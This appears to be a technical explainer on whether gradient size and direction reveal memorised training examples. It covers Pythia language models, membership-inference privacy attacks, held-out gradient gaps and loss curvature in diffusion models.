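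To test memorisation, Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20 per cent of the training labels and trained a network until it fitted all of them. The VoG scores of images with shuffled labels differed from those of the rest (p < 0.001), but this is weak evidence that VoG can pick out memorised images. With 10,000 shuffled and 40,000 unshuffled images, a difference in means of 0.04 standard deviations would be enough for that p-value. If the scores were normally distributed, a shuffled image would then score higher than an unshuffled one only about 51 per cent of the time. The actual difference may be larger, but the p-value does not show its size.

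### Memorised text in language models

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (September 2026) tested directly whether gradient size distinguishes memorised text. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with published training data and checkpoints. They counted a sequence as memorised if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For each model, they compared 32 memorised sequences that occurred more than five times in the training data, 32 that occurred at most five times, and two control groups of unmemorised sequences with similar numbers of repetitions.

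Their method splits the effect of an update on a sequence's loss into three factors: the length of the sequence's gradient, the length of the update, and the cosine of the angle between them. In the 1-billion-parameter model, both lengths followed similar trends in all four groups. The often-repeated memorised sequences had the longest gradients on average, even though the model predicted them well, which suggests that high sensitivity can keep a memorised example's gradient large. Memorised sequences with few repetitions had shorter gradients late in training and resembled the control groups earlier. A search for large gradients would therefore tend to miss texts that a model memorises after seeing them only a few times.

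Gradient direction separated the groups better. Eichin and colleagues measured self-alignment, the cosine between a sequence's gradient and the update that training on that sequence would cause. With small steps of plain SGD, the cosine would be 1 for every sequence, but Pythia's optimiser divides each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's typical size in recent gradients. If a sequence has the gradient (3, 4) and the typical sizes are 1 and 4, the update is proportional to (3, 1) and the cosine is 0.82. For most of training, self-alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for often-repeated memorised sequences, about 0.25 for rarely repeated ones and about 0.18 for both control groups.

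Updates from other training data also tended to undo memorisation of often-repeated sequences, but on average had little effect on rarely repeated ones. Eichin and colleagues suggest that this is why some sequences need many repetitions. Self-alignment concerns a sequence's effect on itself, whereas coherence measures agreement between different examples.

They then trained a simple classifier to predict which of the 128 sequences the finished model would memorise. At step 10,000 it was right 84.4 per cent of the time using only the loss, 75.0 per cent using only the gradient features, and 90.6 per cent using both. Using both gave eight more correct predictions than using the loss alone. The improvement was larger in the model with 6.9 billion parameters, from 77.3 to 88.3 per cent. Gradients therefore improve the predictions here when combined with the loss, although they are less accurate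 than the loss on their own.

The measurements are approximate. Pythia's developers did not publish the optimiser's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues simulated updates at the available checkpoints, left out momentum and estimated the rescaling. They also could not reproduce the exact text for 10 to 20 per cent of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences.

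### Training examples compared with held-out ones

Comparing gradient norms on training examples with those on held-out examples from the same source reveals a generalisation gap. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every training image and on 90 per cent of held-out images, but is confidently wrong on the other 10 per cent. The average residual is about 0.01 on the training images and 0.15 on the held-out ones. If the sensitivities are similar, held-out gradients are on average about 14 times as long as training gradients.

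Privacy attacks use this difference to guess whether a model was trained on a given example. One such attack on language models, by Song, Zhang and colleagues, relies partly on the expectation that training examples have smaller gradient norms. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports systematic differences in gradients as a language model becomes familiar with a text.

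Among training examples alone, the relationship can go the other way, and those with larger gradients may be easier for an attacker to identify as training data. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, notes that this does not always happen and warns that links between gradient norms and memorisation are not causal. The two patterns are compatible because training shrinks the gradients of most examples, but the hardest ones to fit may keep larger gradients than the rest. The model's predictions on these examples may also depend most on their having been in the training set.

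Detecting overfitting in the narrow sense would require tracking held-out gradients over time. But the held-out loss needs the same data, takes less computation and can be more sensitive. For example, if the probability of the correct class on a misclassified image falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. If one wrong class gets the remaining probability, the norm of the residual rises only from 1.40 to 1.41, because it was already near its maximum.

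In image generators, comparing the curvature of the loss on training and held-out images can detect memorisation that the held-out loss misses. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models trained on photographs of faces began to copy training images while their held-out loss was still falling. The curvature of the loss with respect to the input rose on training images, while on held-out images it fell to a minimum and then rose once copying became common. The paper proposes stopping training when the difference between the two curvatures passes a threshold, which depends on how much copying one is willing to accept. This method still requires held-out images.
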